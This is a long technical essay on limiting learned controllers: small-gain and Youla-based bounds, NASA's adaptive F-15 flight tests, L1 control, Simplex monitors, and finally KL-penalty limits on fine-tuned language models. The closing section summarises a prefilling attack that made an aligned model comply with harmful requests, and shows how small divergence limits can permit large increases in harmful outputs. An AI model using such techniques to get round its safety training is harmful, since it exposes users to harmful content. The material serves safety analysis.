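‖ŵ‖ ≤ (g_Δ g_F + 1)‖w‖ + g_M g_Δ(g_F + 1)‖ŵ‖

As in the proof of the small-gain theorem, the ‖ŵ‖ terms can move to one side, and the result is a finite bound if

g_M < 1 / (g_Δ(g_F + 1))

The table applies this to a system with a gain of 5, such as the one-number loop.

| Gain of the mismatch | Correction's gain must stay below | Multiple of the plain limit of 0.2 |
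|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – |
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 83 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 0.2 | 1 |

The advantage over the plain limit disappears at a mismatch of about 0.83. For comparison, a model that represented the effect of the action correctly but left out the current state would have a mismatch of 0.8 in this loop.

The last column overstates the benefit because the two limits apply to responses to different signals. A prediction error is usually smaller than the state it leads to. In this loop, under a steady disturbance, it is one-fifth as large. It is fairer to compare the same correction in both forms. The correction d = −0.5x has a gain of 0.5 and fails the plain test. Written as a response to prediction errors, it has a gain of 0.71 and passes the new test for any mismatch below about 0.23.

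The new limit is exact for the worst case in this loop. Suppose the real next state is 0.8x + d but the model predicts 0.7x + 0.9d, so each coefficient is off by 0.1. If the correction d is q times the latest prediction error, the loop stops settling when q reaches 1.67. When q is negative, the correction opposes the disturbance, and the loop remains stable down to about −22. Like the plain small-gain limit, the new limit is therefore far too strict for many useful corrections.

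Performance deteriorates well before the limit. Furieri and colleagues' bound on the correction's action is

‖u‖ ≤ g_M(g_Δ g_F + 1) / (1 − g_M g_Δ(g_F + 1)) × ‖w‖

and they give a similar one for the state. With a system gain of 5, the bounds are the following multiples of the disturbance.

| Correction's gain | Action, perfect model | Action, mismatch 0.1 | State, perfect model | State, mismatch 0.1 |
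|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 10 | 23.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 117.5 |

Raising the gain from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the bound on the action by six. Under a steady disturbance, the loop with the model 0.7x + 0.9d actually reaches the figures for a mismatch of 0.1. A correction with a gain of 1.5 is therefore probably useless, even though it is provably stable.

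The mismatch gain is hard to find in practice because it has to cover all states and actions. Furieri and colleagues call computing a bound on it cumbersome for general nonlinear systems. In their tests, vehicles with masses 10 per cent above and below the model's still settled, but the researchers did not check whether the correction met the condition. They advise lowering the correction's gain, since a low enough gain always works if the mismatch gain is finite. But a designer who doesn't know the mismatch gain can't tell whether the correction's gain is low enough. Lowering it is then much like setting a cap by trial, except that theory guarantees a safe setting exists.

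The limit also depends on how the model makes its predictions. In Galimberti and colleagues' version, the model runs on past actions without using measurements, so its errors accumulate. They require the correction's gain to stay below 1 divided by the gain of the difference between the real and modelled responses. In the example, a steady action of 1 moves the real system to 5 and the model to 3, so the difference has a gain of 2 and the limit is 0.5. This is still above the plain limit of 0.2. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) has the same type of condition for controllers built on an invertible learned model.

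### When sensors see only part of the state

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems whose sensors measure only part of the state, possibly with noise. An observer, a model that estimates the full state from past measurements and actions, makes the predictions. The correction is a REN, and the paper calls the combination a Youla-REN.

They also want the loop to be contracting, so that its trajectories approach each other and don't just stay bounded, because a learned controller will meet conditions outside its training data, where stability around one known target is not enough. For systems that are linear or have a fully measured state, they prove that every contracting correction with bounded sensitivity keeps the loop contracting, and they also prove the converse. If a system is both nonlinear and partly measured, such a correction can make the loop lose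 contraction even with a perfect model.

Their counterexample has a single state variable. Leaving out a known reference signal, the system and its observer are

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w

x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t)

The correction is zero while the prediction error x − x̂ is below 0.5. Above that, it is −5 times the excess. With a constant disturbance of w = 2, the state settles at about −1.44 if it starts at x = 0 with an estimate of −1. If it starts at x = −1 with an estimate of 0, it cycles forever through roughly 6.31, −0.92 and −9.33. Without the correction, the state would settle at 4 in both cases.

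Subtracting the observer's equation from the system's gives the next prediction error, 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| + 2. The correction affects this error because it changes x̂, and the absolute values make the error depend on the value of x̂, not just on x − x̂. Without the absolute values, the error would be 0.5(x − x̂) + 2, which does not depend on the correction.

However, the difference between 0.5|x| and 0.5|x̂| is never larger than 0.5|x − x̂|, so the prediction error ends up no larger than 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, no matter how strong the correction is. This bounds the correction, and therefore the state. Barbara and colleagues prove this in general, provided that the base loop and the observer are contracting and the observer is exact when there are no disturbances. Two trajectories may never meet, but the distance between them ends up below a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance, a property they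 call d-tube contraction. The width of the tube depends on the correction's sensitivity, so authority affects how far apart trajectories can stay, but not whether they remain bounded.

The example is artificial because the sensor reads x exactly and the observer ignores the reading. If the observer predicted from the measured x, its prediction error would be exactly w and the problem would disappear. This isn't possible when measurements are noisy or missing. Limiting the correction's gain can also restore full contraction, and Barbara and colleagues do this when the model is uncertain.

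### Experiments with uncertain systems

One of their experiments uses a well-known linear control problem whose best controller lies very close to instability. They trained the same type of network in two ways, as a Youla-REN and as an ordinary residual correction that reads the measurements directly. Some of the residual policies beat the base policy over the 100 simulated seconds of a training run but became unstable in longer runs, so a test of that length would have missed the instability. The Youla-REN came close to optimal performance and stayed stable.

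In another experiment, a cart balanced a pole whose mass could be anything from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base policy's design assumed 0.2 kg. Since the model was now wrong for most masses, the correction needed a gain limit. Barbara and colleagues computed the limit with the small-gain theorem, using a filter that allows more gain at higher frequencies. They did the same for a residual correction, and by their published constants, the Youla-REN was allowed about 230 times as much gain at every frequency. The correction's actions affect prediction errors much less than they affect the measurements themselves, so the theorem allows more gain when the correction responds only to prediction errors.

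The residual correction limited to a tiny gain performed very badly. A residual network with no gain limit did well for most pole masses but became unstable for the lightest poles when runs lasted longer than in training. The Youla-REN was stable over the whole range of masses in runs eight times as long as in training. It performed almost as well as the best fixed linear controller designed using the true mass.

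These results are good evidence that a correction should respond to prediction errors when a decent model is available. But the cart and pole followed linear equations with one uncertain number, which made the gain limit easy to compute. Barbara and colleagues say that tight bounds for complex systems such as robots have not yet been achieved.

### Base policies that work only near the target

The results so far assume a base policy that stabilises the system from every starting point. Few real machines have one, because engineers usually design a linear controller for small deviations, and it works only within some distance of the target. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) extends the theory to these local controllers.

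A controller is locally exponentially stabilising if all sufficiently small deviations shrink exponentially. Furieri proves that a controller has this property if it is the sum of a linear feedback that stabilises the linearised system and a stable learned part that responds to the difference between the state and the controller's estimate of it. Conversely, every smooth, locally exponentially stabilising controller with access to the state can be written as such a sum.

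The theorem guarantees only that c is positive. Furieri notes that the size of the safe region is not prescribed, and suggests combining the method with techniques that estimate and enlarge it.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Consider

dx/dt = −x + x³ + u

With u = 0, the state returns to zero from any starting point between −1 and 1 and diverges from any point beyond them. Suppose the controller's estimate starts at zero, its difference from the true state decays as e⁻ᵗ, and the correction is ten times this difference. The theorem's conditions hold, but if the state starts at 0.25, the correction pushes it past 1 before fading, and the state never returns. With a factor of 100, the state diverges even from 0.03. The loop is locally exponentially stable in all these cases, but the safe region shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the correction's gain.

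Furieri also compared three types of correction on a simulated cart and pendulum that had to avoid two obstacles. All three had about 7,300 parameters, used the same linear base policy, and were trained five times from different random starting weights. The stable correction reached a lower training cost in fewer episodes than the others. A residual network with memory eventually reached a similar cost but had no stability guarantee. A simpler residual network failed in one run because the system became unstable, and its cost rose sharply in two others. Five runs are few, but the theorem rules out failures of this kind near the target. The theorem assumes an exact model, and Furieri leaves model uncertainty to later work.

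### What stability leaves out

A stable correction can still violate a constraint. In the one-number loop, suppose the allowed set is |x| ≤ 1 and the correction is five times the prediction error. A push of 0.2 moves the state to 0.2 and then to 1.16, which is outside the allowed set.

Furieri and colleagues measured the same problem on their two vehicles by adding a rule that neither may go more than 0.1 above the height of its target. With a correction trained without regard to the rule, the vehicles broke it 67.49 per cent of the time, averaged over 100 runs. Adding a penalty for violations reduced this to 5.43 per cent. The stability theorem applies to both corrections. The penalty discourages violations during training but does not rule them out, and in 2024 the team described constraints that hold by design as an open challenge.

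*Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) projects the correction's output onto a set of allowed inputs. If this set includes zero, the projection can only make the correction smaller, so the stability argument still holds. A clipped residual correction can hold the joint away from its target indefinitely, but a clipped correction that responds only to prediction errors fades once the disturbances stop, and the joint returns to its target. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) also deals with limits on the state, which matter more for safety than input limits and are harder to enforce.

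Stability also doesn't depend on the correction's training objective, so the designer doesn't have to build stability into it. Barbara and colleagues trained one Youla-REN on an objective that penalised only control effort. Doing nothing would minimise this objective but make the system unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the penalty while keeping the system stable.

The stability guarantee is the same for a bad objective as for a good one. The Youla form covers every stability-preserving controller, including harmful ones. If someone reversed the sign of the collision penalty in the vehicle experiment, training would reward the vehicles for driving into each other on the way to their targets, and the proof of stability would still hold.

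## Aircraft whose flight controller learns in the air

A damaged aircraft needs a new correction within seconds, and nobody can train one in advance for every kind of damage, so some flight controllers keep learning in flight. The proofs for corrections that respond to prediction errors don't cover this, because they allow changes mid-run only when the state is small. Adaptive control, the theory of controllers that adjust themselves continuously, began with autopilots in the early 1950s. Work on it slowed after an X-15 rocket plane crashed, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues recount in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

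### Faster learning tolerates less delay

Let x be the error in an aircraft's roll rate, which the base policy shrinks at a rate of 1 per second. Damage adds a constant push w of unknown size. The learned correction subtracts an estimate ŵ of this push:

dx/dt = −x + w − ŵ

dŵ/dt = γx

The estimate rises while the error is positive and stops changing only when the error is zero, which requires ŵ = w. The constant γ is the learning rate.

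The stability proof assumes that the correction acts instantly. It uses the Lyapunov function V = x² + (w − ŵ)²/γ, whose rate of change is −2x². V therefore never rises, and the error goes to zero for every positive γ, so under this assumption the controller can learn at any speed. Real computers and actuators take time, and the table shows what happens if the correction arrives late.

| Learning rate γ | Largest error after a sudden push of 1, no delay | Delay at which the loop stops settling |
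|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, permanently | no limit |
| 1 | 0.55 | 1.15 s |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 s |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 s |

At high learning rates γ, the system tolerates a delay of up to about 1/γ seconds. A fast learner keeps raising its estimate until the error responds, and by then the estimate has overshot. On the NASA aircraft that Burken and colleagues worked on, the learned commands took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to reach the flight computer. In this example, such a delay would limit γ to between 16 and 20.

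The learning rate γ affects how much authority the correction has, although nothing caps the correction itself. The small-gain theorem can't provide a limit on γ because the estimate adds up past errors, which makes the gain from the error to the correction infinite.

### Controllers that were stable only on paper

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that much more general adaptive laws were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) challenged the assumptions behind these proofs in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The proofs require the designer to know, in effect, how many stages of lag separate an action from its measured result, and they assume there are no disturbances. Real machines always have some fast dynamics that the model omits, and they are always subject to some disturbance, even if it is only hum from the mains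 supply.

Rohrs and colleagues showed that the learning step common to these laws has infinite gain, and described two ways this can destabilise a loop. In the first, the command or a disturbance oscillates at a frequency where the real system lags by half a cycle. The correction then reinforces the oscillation instead of opposing it, and learning keeps strengthening the correction. In the second, a lasting disturbance of any frequency, including a constant one, is enough to make the learned gain drift upwards until it excites the dynamics missing from the model.

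The drift appears in the example if the correction is −kx and the controller learns the gain k by the rule dk/dt = γx². Since γx² is never negative, k can only rise. Without a delay, the loop is stable for every positive k. With a delay of 0.05 seconds, it becomes unstable once k exceeds about 32. If γ is 10 and a constant push of 1 acts on the aircraft, k takes about 20 minutes to reach that limit from zero. The error would shrink steadily throughout a ten-minute test flight, so the test would not reveal the later instability.

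Rohrs and colleagues concluded in a longer 1983 version that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". When a journal published the work as *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), its editor noted that the paper had prompted discussion for years and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström. The proof of infinite gain is rigorous, but the explanation of how this leads to instability, which Rohrs and colleagues supported with simulations, is partly heuristic.

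Their result applies to learning without safeguards. As a safeguard, a designer can stop learning when errors are small, pull the learned values back towards zero, or keep them within a fixed range. In the example, limiting k to at most 20 would keep the loop stable with a delay of 0.05 seconds. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness for linear systems with a fully measured state by keeping the learned parameters within bounds. Their method gives a delay margin that an engineer can compute, but the designer has to know in advance how large the parameters may need to be.

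### NASA's learning F-15

In 2006 NASA began test flights of a learned correction on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15 fighter. The base policy compares the aircraft's motion with a reference model, which describes how a well-behaved aircraft would respond to the pilot's stick. The base policy then uses a simple aerodynamic model to calculate the control-surface movements, and conventional feedback removes the remaining error. The base policy is robust to moderate changes in the aircraft, and NASA added the learned correction for larger ones.

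The project called the correction a neural network, but it was much simpler than a modern one. For each axis, it computed a weighted sum of a few signals, with seven adjustable weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. Eighty times a second, each weight changed in proportion to the learning rate, the tracking error and the weight's own input signal, with a damping term to limit its growth. Burken and colleagues cite a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded.

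*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes several limits NASA placed on the correction. Each weight had a maximum size and a dead zone, so it stopped learning when its error signal was small. Engineers set the dead zones at 120 per cent of the errors they saw when a healthy simulated aircraft manoeuvred fairly hard.

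The network ran on a single computer with no backup, so a fault could send a full command to the control surfaces. One monitor switched back to the conventional controller if the aircraft left a permitted flight envelope. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated a sudden full nose-up command and found that this monitor acted too late. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g.

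They therefore added a floating limiter, a window that slowly followed the network's command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators allowed. If it reached the edge, the limiter slowed it to the window's speed and stopped the network's learning. If a pitch command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second, the conventional controller took over. With the limiter, acceleration in the same simulation peaked at about 2.3 g.

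The window allows a large correction that builds up slowly, such as the one needed to balance a damaged aircraft, but blocks a large, sudden command that lasts. A rapid oscillation small enough to fit inside the window still passes at full strength, so the limiter protects the airframe but doesn't ensure that the aircraft is pleasant or even safe to fly.

#### An aircraft with less natural stability

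To simulate one failure, engineers changed how the canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. A canard multiplier of 1 is normal, and lower values make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports measurements of how close the pitch loop came to instability. The loop needs a certain gain, or strength of feedback, to hold the aircraft steady, so the table gives the drop in gain that would destabilise it. The extra delay the loop can tolerate is calculated from Bosworth's phase margins.

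| Canard multiplier | Gain drop tolerated, no learning | Gain drop tolerated, with learning | Extra delay tolerated, no learning | Extra delay tolerated, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 0.24 s | 0.21 s |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 0.24 s | 0.20 s |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 0.21 s | 0.22 s |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 0.15 s | 0.21 s |

Learning helped most in the most severe failure (−1.5), where it more than doubled the drop in gain the loop could tolerate and also made the loop more tolerant of delay. In the two milder failures, it raised the gain margin but slightly reduced the tolerance for delay, the same trade-off as in the scalar example.

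These figures come from an analysis that froze the weights at their average values during a test manoeuvre. In flight, when the pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights kept changing, one reached its limit, and the loop gain rose further. The aircraft followed its reference model more closely but had less margin at high frequencies, where Bosworth warns that the controller could eventually excite structural vibrations. The learning law responds only to tracking error, so it does not react to a shrinking margin until oscillations begin.

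#### A frozen tail surface

For the other simulated failure, engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching effect and rolled the aircraft. Two pilots flew close formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The table gives the ratings Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report for holding a precise position.

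| Stabilator position | Pilot | No learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The pilots generally found the pitch response better with learning, but the learned correction introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's control inputs fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. Both ratings of 7 came from such oscillations in roll.

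Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillations to two weights. A pitch weight had grown to reduce unwanted pitching during rolls, but it also distorted the roll response. In their model, a larger value of one roll weight would have restored a normal response. That weight never learned the value because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone, even during the oscillation. This limit was meant to make learning safer, but it blocked the roll weight's correction while allowing the pitch weight to grow.

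The pilots were learning as well as the network, and the stability proof covered only the network's learning. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same failure. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the pilots adapted to the failure better than the team had expected, which left less for the network to improve.

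#### A slower learner that worked better

Burken and colleagues also found that one input was poorly chosen. It was the output of the conventional feedback controller, which depends on the same error that drives learning. The product of this input and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight tended to grow in one direction, like k in the drift example. Delays caused errors that learning could not remove. The growing weight then caused oscillations, which made it grow faster.

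The redesign dropped this input, gave each axis a single dead zone, and made unused weights decay. It also slowed learning during violent manoeuvres by dividing the learning rate by 1 plus a weighted sum of the squared inputs. For instance, a single input of size 3 with a weighting of 1 slows learning to a tenth of its normal speed.

With the stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without learning, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesigned one. In banking manoeuvres, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with the redesign. The improvement looks real, although the ratings came from very few flights.

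The original system also needed a lot of tuning by people who knew which failures they would test in flight. Bomben and colleagues admit that this tuning "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

### Learning fast and acting slowly

*L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) presents a way to learn quickly without changing the controls just as quickly. An estimator compares the aircraft's motion with a model's prediction and quickly calculates the effects missing from the model. A filter then passes only the slowly changing part of this estimate to the actuators. According to the University of Illinois' *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control*, the delay the system can tolerate stays above a positive minimum however fast the estimator learns.

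Return to the roll-rate example, and let the unknown effect be f = θx + w. It now includes a part that reacts to the state, with |θ| no larger than L. The correction u follows the estimate f̂ through a filter of bandwidth ω:

dx/dt = −x + u + f

du/dt = −ω(u + f̂)

If the estimator is fast, f̂ is almost equal to f, and the correction cancels everything in f that changes slowly compared with the filter. Let g be the gain from f to x that remains. Since f reacts to x with a gain of at most L, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability if

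gL < 1

In general, g is the peak gain of H(1 − C), where H is the response of the system under its base policy and C is the filter. Mathematicians call this gain the L1 norm, which gives the method its name. The learning rate does not appear in the condition. For this loop, g = (2/ω) × ω^(−1/(ω−1)), which gives the following limits when learning is very fast. The last two columns assume θ = 0, so the push is the only unknown.

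| Filter bandwidth ω | Largest model error L allowed | Largest error after a sudden push of 1, no delay | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.79 s |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 s |
| 50 | 27 | 0.02 | 0.03 s |

The filter's bandwidth, instead of the learning rate, now measures how much authority the learned correction has. A wider filter corrects larger model errors but tolerates less delay. Filtering still improves the trade-off. With a bandwidth of 10, the error is slightly smaller than it was under the unfiltered law at γ = 100, and the system tolerates about 16 times as much delay.

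Engineers also tested an L1 controller on a small unmanned aircraft to which they had added unmodelled dynamics based on Rohrs and colleagues' example. The control loop stayed stable and performed predictably.

In *L1-Adaptive Control*, Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) analyse a simple system with a measurable state and conclude that adding the filter to a standard adaptive controller worsens both its performance and its robustness. The University of Illinois group that developed L1 adaptive control published a detailed rebuttal.

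The critics are right that the filter reduces performance in the scalar loop. Without delay, an unfiltered learner can make the error after a push as small as the designer likes by learning faster, whereas a filter of bandwidth 10 leaves an error of 0.08. But the filter clearly increases the loop's tolerance for delay, so the critics' claim about robustness does not hold for this loop.

The example also raises a more basic doubt. When learning is very fast, f̂ equals dx/dt + x − u, and substituting this into the filter equation gives

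u = −ωx − ω × (the error accumulated so far)

This is a proportional-integral controller, the most common type in industry, and it contains no learned quantity. An engineer could have designed it without an estimator and obtained the same table. This is reassuring for safety because a fixed linear controller is easy to analyse, but it means that little of the result can be credited to learning.

### Full authority inside a recoverable region

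A designer can also leave the learned controller's commands unrestricted and monitor the system's state instead. The learned controller keeps control as long as the base policy could recover from any state the system might reach next. Once that condition is about to fail, a monitor hands control to the base policy while it can still recover. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes this approach, called the Simplex architecture. Aerospace engineers call methods of this type run-time assurance.

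A joint that drifts away without control follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), where x is the error and u is the actuator's push, which is at most 0.2 in either direction. The allowed set is |x| ≤ 1. The base policy is u(t) = −0.4x(t), capped at the actuator's limit. It brings the joint back from any error smaller than 1 in size. At 1 the drift equals the actuator's full push, and beyond that no controller can recover.

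The monitor must act well before the error reaches 1. In one step, the worst learned action takes the error from |x| to 1.2|x| + 0.2, which is below 1 only if |x| is below 0.67. Inside that limit, the learned controller can take any action and learn at any speed, and the state stays in the allowed set. The guarantee covers only that constraint, so a bad learned controller could keep driving the joint to the boundary, with the base policy bringing it back each time, and the joint would never settle.

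The proof has three parts. First, the base policy must be able to return from every state in the recovery region without breaking a constraint. Second, no action by the learned controller may take the system out of that region before the monitor can respond, allowing for delays and sensor errors. Third, the monitor, the switch and the base policy must work when needed, which is much easier to check if they are simple. NASA's envelope monitor failed on the second part because its threshold did not allow for the aircraft's momentum.

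These protections can fail if the model is wrong, even when neither controller malfunctions. Suppose the joint's true factor is 1.3 instead of 1.2, a difference of 8 per cent. The base policy can then recover only from errors below 0.67, so the monitor should switch at 0.36. A monitor built on the wrong model would not switch at an error of 0.5. The learned controller can then increase the error to 0.85, and when the base policy takes over with its full push, the error grows to 0.91 and keeps growing.

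A safer design computes the recovery region for the worst model that the engineer considers possible, which leaves the learned controller less freedom. This is difficult for aircraft because damage changes the dynamics that the calculation depends on. NASA's team did not test larger stabilator failures in flight, partly because a sudden return to the conventional controller could have jolted the aircraft too hard.

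### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controllers. Its protection against bad controllers dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft safe, and engineers left it unchanged when they upgraded the jet to run machine-learning software. Like Simplex, the system restricts where the aircraft may go and does not depend on how the learned controller works.

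That independence probably made rapid development easier. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team went from installing live AI agents to flying them in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in less than a year. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. A safety case that depended on the details of the agents would have needed reanalysis after each change.

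The team began with defensive manoeuvres before it allowed nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. A collision monitor therefore has to predict the paths of both jets, and its recovery calculation depends on what the other pilot does as well as on the X-62A's dynamics.

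More recently, the school's students and Lockheed Martin used the jet to test agents that evade missiles (*Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA*, The Aviationist, 2026). The company says the flights proved that people can safely monitor, understand and control such agents in real time. The flights support the claim about control more directly than the one about understanding, because a limit on the aircraft's state works equally well on an agent that nobody understands. Flying a deliberately bad agent would be a stronger test of the safety trips. Kim and colleagues tested their robot arm's limit this way.

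## Language models held close to their base by a KL penalty

The safety trips on the X-62A work because engineers can specify which states the aircraft must avoid. Nobody can specify harmful text in the same way, so developers who train an aligned language model further often limit how far its outputs can drift from those of the model they already trust.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far, and a program draws one. In reinforcement learning the model answers many prompts, a scoring program rewards each answer, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual objective is

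average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero if the two models are identical, and large if π often produces responses that are very unlikely under π₀. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which π₀ is a fixed copy, most often of the instruction-tuned model, and trainers estimate the divergence from the probabilities that both models assign to the generated tokens.

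The KL divergence from the base policy measures how much the correction changes the base's behavior. A penalty discourages divergence but doesn't cap it, so a large enough reward can still lead to a large divergence. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Once their agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty high enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They set a fixed limit on the divergence instead.

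### Small divergences add up over a response

Text generation is a closed loop in which each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a small change at the start can redirect everything after it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave an aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful requests along with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, and let it continue. The model almost never answered these requests harmfully on its own, but it did so in 42 per cent of cases after five such tokens and in 57 per cent after forty.

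The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The divergence over whole responses therefore equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over responses that the new model writes. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

The total grows in proportion to length and does not explode like the error in an unstable loop. But it doesn't shrink either, because early divergences stay in the total even if the two models agree on every later token, just as pushes persist in the one-number loop with a factor of 1.

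### What a limit permits for a rare harmful output

Suppose the base model gives a harmful response to some prompt with probability p, and the new model does so with probability q. Sort all possible responses into two bins, harmful and harmless. By the data-processing inequality, sorting outcomes into bins can't increase the divergence between two distributions. If D is the divergence over whole responses, then

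q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The largest q that satisfies this is the highest rate of harm possible under the limit. For p = 0.000001 and D = 1, it is about 0.095. The first term is then 0.095 × ln(95,000), or 1.09, and the second is about −0.09. The harmful output has become 95,000 times as likely, but the first term is only 1.09 because it takes the logarithm of that factor, about 11.5, and multiplies it by q.

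The table gives the permitted rate when the base probability is one in a million. The third column uses Pinsker's inequality, a simpler bound that many papers use instead. The last column treats the same number as a limit on the log-ratio ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) of every response.

| Limit (nats) | Harm permitted by the divergence limit | Harm permitted by Pinsker's bound | Harm permitted if no log-ratio exceeds the limit |
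|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000014 | 0.001% | 0.26% | 1.0 in a million |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 1.01 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% | 2.7 in a million |
| 5 | 41% | no limit | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 76% | no limit | 2.2% |

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens, which permits the probability of a harmful output to rise from one in a million to 41 per cent. To keep the rise to tenfold, the total divergence must stay below about 0.000014 nats. At 13.8 nats, the model may produce the harmful output every time.

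These permitted rates are the exact maximums over all models within the limit. A model reaches them if it writes harmful responses with probability q and keeps the base model's relative probabilities within each bin. The small-gain limit of 0.2 in the first section was exact in the same sense.

Making the base model safer barely reduces the harm that a KL limit permits. If p, the base model's probability of harmful output, is one in a billion instead of one in a million, a limit of 1 nat still allows the tuned model a probability of 5.9 per cent. With a limit on every log-ratio, the same change in p would reduce the permitted harm a thousandfold.

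Published bounds are often looser than the exact one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the Pinsker form, in which the rate of harm changes by at most √(D/2). *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses √(2D), which is twice as large. Both bounds are correct, but they are not very informative when harm is rare.

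A small average divergence also allows large changes on a few prompts. If 1 per cent of prompts ask for something harmful and the divergence averages 0.05 nats over all prompts, the harmful prompts could account for all of it, at 5 nats each. Latif and colleagues add that a limit on divergence applies only under the conditions in which it was measured. They trained the model with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, then tested it without that prompt. A small divergence with the system prompt does not bound the change in harm without it. Their logged divergence was also a biased estimate, because the program gave likely tokens extra weight when sampling but compared the models using the unmodified probabilities.

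### Limiting every output instead of the average

A KL divergence limit restricts the average log-ratio between the tuned model and its base, while a log-ratio limit restricts it for every output. Clipping the correction in the one-number loop limits every push. If only the average push over 1,000 steps had to stay at or below 0.1, the correction could do nothing for 999 steps and then push by 100. A KL limit likewise allows the probability of a harmful output to change by a very large factor, as long as the output remains rare enough.

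*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the ratio directly. It starts with a safe policy whose risk is already below a chosen level, and caps the probability of each action at a fixed multiple of the safe policy's, using calibration data to choose the multiple. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which loosens the cap somewhat. If the cap removes a fifth of the total probability, rescaling raises each remaining ratio by a quarter.

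For a language model, rescaling over whole responses would require summing over an astronomical number of texts. A designer can cap the log-ratio for each token instead, but the log-ratios add up over a response. With a cap of 0.01 per token, a 500-token response can become 148 times as likely as under the base model. This is still far better than the 41 per cent probability that is possible when the same numbers limit only the average log-ratio.

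### Using what is known about the reward

The rates in the table assume that training pushes the model towards harm as hard as the limit allows. The penalised objective has a known optimum, which is usually much less hostile:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training reaches the optimum, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. With β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response can reach a probability of at most about 2.2 per cent.

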